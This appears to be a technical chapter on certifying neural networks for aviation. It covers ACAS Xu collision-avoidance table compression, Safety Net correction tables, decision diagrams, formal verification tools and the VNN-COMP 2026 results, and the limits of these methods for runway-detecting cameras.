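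Whatever takes over from the network must also be safe at that moment. During taxiing, a monitor can stop the aircraft. Cima and colleagues describe a research system that brakes if GPS shows the aircraft too far from its path, or if conventional image processing disagrees with the network about the centreline. But stopping on an active runway may create a new danger. During a landing, the pilots can continue by eye, use radio guidance or climb away for another attempt. They may have little time, since an airliner at 140 knots covers the last 0.3 nautical miles in under eight seconds.

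The safety analysis needs a separate failure rate for the fallback. In the example, the monitor rejects 5.9% of all approaches, whether correctly or falsely. To keep failures of the fallback below 1 in 10,000 approaches, the fallback may fail on at most 1.7 in 1,000 of the approaches it receives. The company can't use the fallback's average record to show that it meets this limit, because the monitor switches to it more often in fog, glare and darkness, when pilots also have trouble seeing the runway.

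## Networks small enough to check completely

Every bound so far allows for inputs that nobody tested. If a network receives only a few numbers, its developers may be able to test every possible input, and then they need no statistical bound. This works only if the inputs take a limited number of values, someone knows the correct output for each combination, and the network can process every combination in a reasonable time. Collision avoidance networks meet these conditions because they are compressed copies of a table that already contains the correct outputs.

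### Compressing a table of advice

ACAS X is a family of systems meant to replace TCAS II, the present collision-avoidance system, which often gives unnecessary alerts. Its designers divided each quantity that describes an encounter into steps. For every combination of steps, a program calculated in advance the expected penalty for each possible advisory, weighing collisions against needless alerts, and stored the results in a table. In flight, a computer looks up the current encounter in the table and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

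ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. It advises either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each previous advisory has its own table of nearly 90 million entries. The tables take up more than 2 GB, and Christensen and colleagues say the system needs at least 4 GiB of memory to run. They note that the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB.

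*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the usual replacement, a set of 45 small networks that together take up about 3 MB. Each network covers one previous advisory and one interval of the time until separation is lost, so it needs only five inputs.

The networks copy the tables least accurately where accuracy matters most, when the tables call for a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of points where the advice was no manoeuvre, but on only 57% to 70% where it was to turn. An overall average hides this difference. If nine tenths of the points needed no manoeuvre, the network with the 57% score would still agree with its table on 94% of points. The comparison counts any difference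 as an error, so some of the mismatches may be mild, such as a weak turn instead of a strong one.

### How a Safety Net works

A *Safety Net* keeps the network and corrects its mistakes. Christensen and colleagues built one for HorizontalCAS and one for VerticalCAS, simplified research versions of ACAS Xu and of its counterpart for airliners, ACAS Xa. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the finished table. HorizontalCAS splits it among 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each (32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings). VerticalCAS splits it among nine networks with 4,053,465 points each.
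2. Train each network on all of its grid points. There is no separate test set, because the network has to memorise the table instead of generalising from a sample.
3. Run the trained network on every grid point and compare each answer with the table.
4. Store every point where the network is wrong, together with the correct advisory, in a small correction table.
5. In flight, round the measured encounter to the nearest grid point and look it up in the correction table. If the point is there, use the stored advisory. If not, run the network.

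The network and its correction table together match the original table at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the correction table longer, so developers can choose the design that takes up the least memory. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units. Small networks made far fewer errors when they were trained to predict only the best advisory instead of the value of every advisory.

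| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid points, all networks | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points to correct (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit into 512 MB and answer in under a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, while ACAS X needs one answer a second. The comparison with 4 GiB is too favourable, however, because that figure is for the full ACAS X, a much larger system. A plain list that stored only the best advisory for each grid point, in one byte, would take 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would cut the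 vertical system to about 20 MiB.

They also warn that a Safety Net for the real system would be much larger. At a similar grid spacing, the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network instead of 53,792. If 40 networks were still wrong on 0.35% of points, they would need 168 million corrections, or about 2.2 GB at 13 bytes each. Whether the method saves enough memory therefore depends on how well networks can learn the full table, which this study did not test.

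### An exact copy without a network

Boniol and colleagues compressed the full ACAS Xu tables without any learning. They wrote each table position as 30 binary digits and built a *binary decision diagram*, which tests one digit at a time until it reaches the advisory. Two paths merge when the remaining digits determine the advisory in the same way. Most paths merge because large regions of the table give the same advice. Changing the order in which the digits are tested cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

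The five diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each table. The tables also store the cost of every advisory, which the diagrams leave out. Adjusting for this, Boniol and colleagues put a table at about 94 MB, still more than 30 times the size of a diagram. They checked the resulting program against every table entry. On four small embedded computers, it answered in 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 microseconds for the networks.

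Without the costs, the diagrams can handle only one other aircraft at a time, because ACAS Xu combines costs when it has to avoid several. A Safety Net whose network learned only the best advisory presumably has the same limitation. But a decision diagram is ordinary software, and an applicant could certify it without meeting any of EASA's objectives for machine learning. An authority could reasonably ask why the applicant needs a network for this task.

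### Checking boxes instead of points

The sweep is complete because measurements are rounded, so the network receives only grid points in flight and its behaviour between them doesn't matter. An earlier Safety Net, which Damour, De Grancey and colleagues describe in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), gives the network unrounded measurements, so they also had to check the space between the points.

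They used the table's grid lines to divide the input space into boxes. For each box, a verification program tried to prove that the network's advisories are consistent with the table everywhere in the box. If the proof failed, the box and its table entries went into the correction table. A fast program handled most boxes and passed the undecided ones to slower, more exact programs.

The guarantee is stronger because each box contains infinitely many possible encounters, but proving it takes much more work. Damour and colleagues fixed the time to loss of separation and each aircraft's speed, which still left 304,000 boxes. Their two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases.

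### Proving a property over a region

The programs that check boxes can also prove more general statements about a network, without a table of answers. A *property* states that the output meets some condition for every input in some region. In a collision-avoidance example from Boniol and colleagues, the advice should be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is almost directly behind, on nearly the same heading, no faster, and between 8,500 and 62,000 feet away.

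The proof relies on the fact that each unit in these networks outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For any given combination of units with positive sums, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

Tools avoid checking most of these combinations by calculating ranges. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 3, so the unit may or may not pass it on. In the part of the region where a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.5, the sum lies between 0.5 and 3, so the unit always passes it on and behaves linearly. The tool carries such ranges through to the output. If the output ranges rule out the wrong advisory, the property holds in that part. If not, the tool divides the region further until it has a proof,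 finds an input that breaks the property, or runs out of time.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the first such tools and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. The paper notes that earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot prove that a network has no faults. By the zero-failure rule, if that many independent encounters produced no failures, the failure rate would be below about 2 in a million, with 95% confidence. A proof covers every input in its region, including very unlikely ones.

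### What the tools can do in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools. Each case has a network, a property and a time limit. The table shows the results for some of the benchmarks closest to aviation, with two image benchmarks for comparison. "Proved" and "violated" are the best tool's results.

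| Benchmark | Network inputs | Cases | Proved | Violated | Tools that decided every case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| Taxiing from generated images | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 9 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 400 to 800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 7 |
| Sheared handwritten digits | 792 | 72 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| Small colour photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | None |

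When researchers first checked properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some cases took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all the cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

The benchmark on sheared digits deals directly with distribution shift. It joins a classifier to a *generative model*, a network that produces images, which has been trained to shear a digit the way handwriting slants. Verification tools must prove that the classifier stays right for every sheared version of a given digit within a set range. This is much closer to a real shift than random changes to pixels. But each proof covers one original digit and only the kinds of shear the generative model has learned. The equivalent for a runway detector would be a proof that it finds the runway in one photograph under every fog that a fog generator can draw. As with artificial fog in tests, someone would still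 have to show that the generator's fog resembles real fog.

An applicant would also have to show that the tool is reliable. Eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the contest, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. Some errors are hard to detect because the organisers accept a proof unless another tool finds an input that breaks the property. On one image benchmark, a tool reported proofs in all 200 cases, while the next best reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known violations, so it is unclear from the contest whether the 77 extra proofs are correct. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would largely solve this problem.

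Rounding is also a problem, because many verification tools assume exact arithmetic. On the aircraft's hardware, rounding could reverse the ranking of two advisories with almost equal scores. Checking every grid point avoids this if the company runs the check on the same computer that will fly.

### Is the generalisation gap really zero?

Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net makes the generalisation gap "identically zero by construction", so an applicant could meet EASA's objective LM-04 without a statistical bound. They are right for points on the grid, where the result is stronger than any bound in the earlier sections. The error is zero at every grid point, so its average is zero however often each point occurs. An operator could therefore move from quiet to crowded airspace without weakening the guarantee.

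The applicant could promise the zero before training, because the correction table corrects any errors the network makes. This could help meet the separate objective in EASA's Proposed Issue 03 for bounds stated in advance. EASA normally requires separate training and test data, so it would still have to accept a network trained and tested on the same data.

However, the zero refers to agreement with a table at grid points, while EASA defines the generalisation gap using the expected error in operation.

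The grid covers only some of the conditions aircraft meet in operation. HorizontalCAS assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. The network has no speed input, so two jets at 450 knots would get the advice meant for two aircraft at 118 knots. VerticalCAS stops at vertical speeds of 6,000 feet per minute, while the standard for ACAS Xa goes up to 10,000. A monitor could reject encounters outside these limits, but the system would then give no advice for them.

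Rounding also changes the input. HorizontalCAS divides directions into steps of 9°, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's direction in the input by up to 4.5°, or about 3,100 feet to one side at a distance of 40,000 feet. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring entries, so rounding is a deliberate departure from them. Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest entry, in which case rounding would match the original. An applicant should establish which method the original system uses before claiming to match it. If it does interpolate, the applicant could estimate the mismatch by comparing the two systems on random encounters between grid points. At 20 microseconds each, 30 million runs of the HorizontalCAS Safety Net would take ten minutes. The result would again be a statistical bound, but a tight one.

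*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) builds a certification argument for ACAS Xu on patterns meant to fit the draft industry standard. Christensen and colleagues describe the argument as treating the table as the formal specification, so that exact agreement with the table counts as exhaustive verification. This is a sound way to verify software, but it doesn't show that the specification is good.

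Boniol and colleagues used their exact diagrams to test the ten standard properties from *Reluplex* on all five tables. Four of the ten fail on at least one table, and in every failing case the original table gives the advice that breaks the property. The properties may be badly worded, or the table may be wrong in those encounters. A Safety Net would reproduce the table's advice either way.

Sensor errors and unmodelled encounters still cause distribution shift. If a sensor is off by 9° in reporting the other aircraft's direction, the Safety Net returns the table's answer for a different encounter. The concept that Christensen and colleagues adopt also assumes that every aircraft broadcasts its position, so a glider without a transmitter would not appear in the inputs.

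Even with perfect sensors, the rate of near collisions depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose following the table leads to a near collision in 1 in 10,000 ordinary encounters, and in 1 in 100 where the other aircraft turns sharply. If sharp turns rise from 1% to 5% of encounters, the rate triples from about 2 to 6 in 10,000, even though Safety Net still matches the table exactly. The safety assessment needs this rate, so it still needs a bound that allows for such shifts. The work by Stefani and colleagues on matching simulated encounters to a target distribution therefore remains necessary even for a system that never disagrees with its table.

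### Why the method doesn't extend to cameras

A runway detector has far too many possible images to check them all, and it has no table of correct answers. A program can calculate the best advisory for any encounter from a model of how aircraft move, but no formula gives the positions of the runway corners in an arbitrary picture. Those answers come from people or surveyed positions, one image at a time. A Safety Net therefore has nothing to compare the network with on unlabelled images.

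Verification tools can handle some image networks, but they usually prove much narrower statements. A typical property is that the answer stays the same if every pixel value of one photograph changes by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels, this covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ of some 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. Haze changes pixels by much more than 1, so such a proof does not cover the airline's winter conditions. These proofs are more useful for EASA's stability objective.

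The taxiing benchmark in the 2026 contest shows a way to cover larger changes. Its network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers representing the surroundings. A generative model turns all four into a camera image, and a controller network steers from that image. Because the combined network has only four inputs, tools can check it over whole ranges of positions, and nine tools settled every case.

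Those proofs cover only images the generative model can produce. If the model never learned to produce skid marks or a wet surface, images showing them are outside the proof, however wide the range of the two numbers. The company would have to estimate how often real camera images are unlike any the model can produce. This share is η in the earlier bound for shifted data, and only data from real flights can put an upper limit on it.
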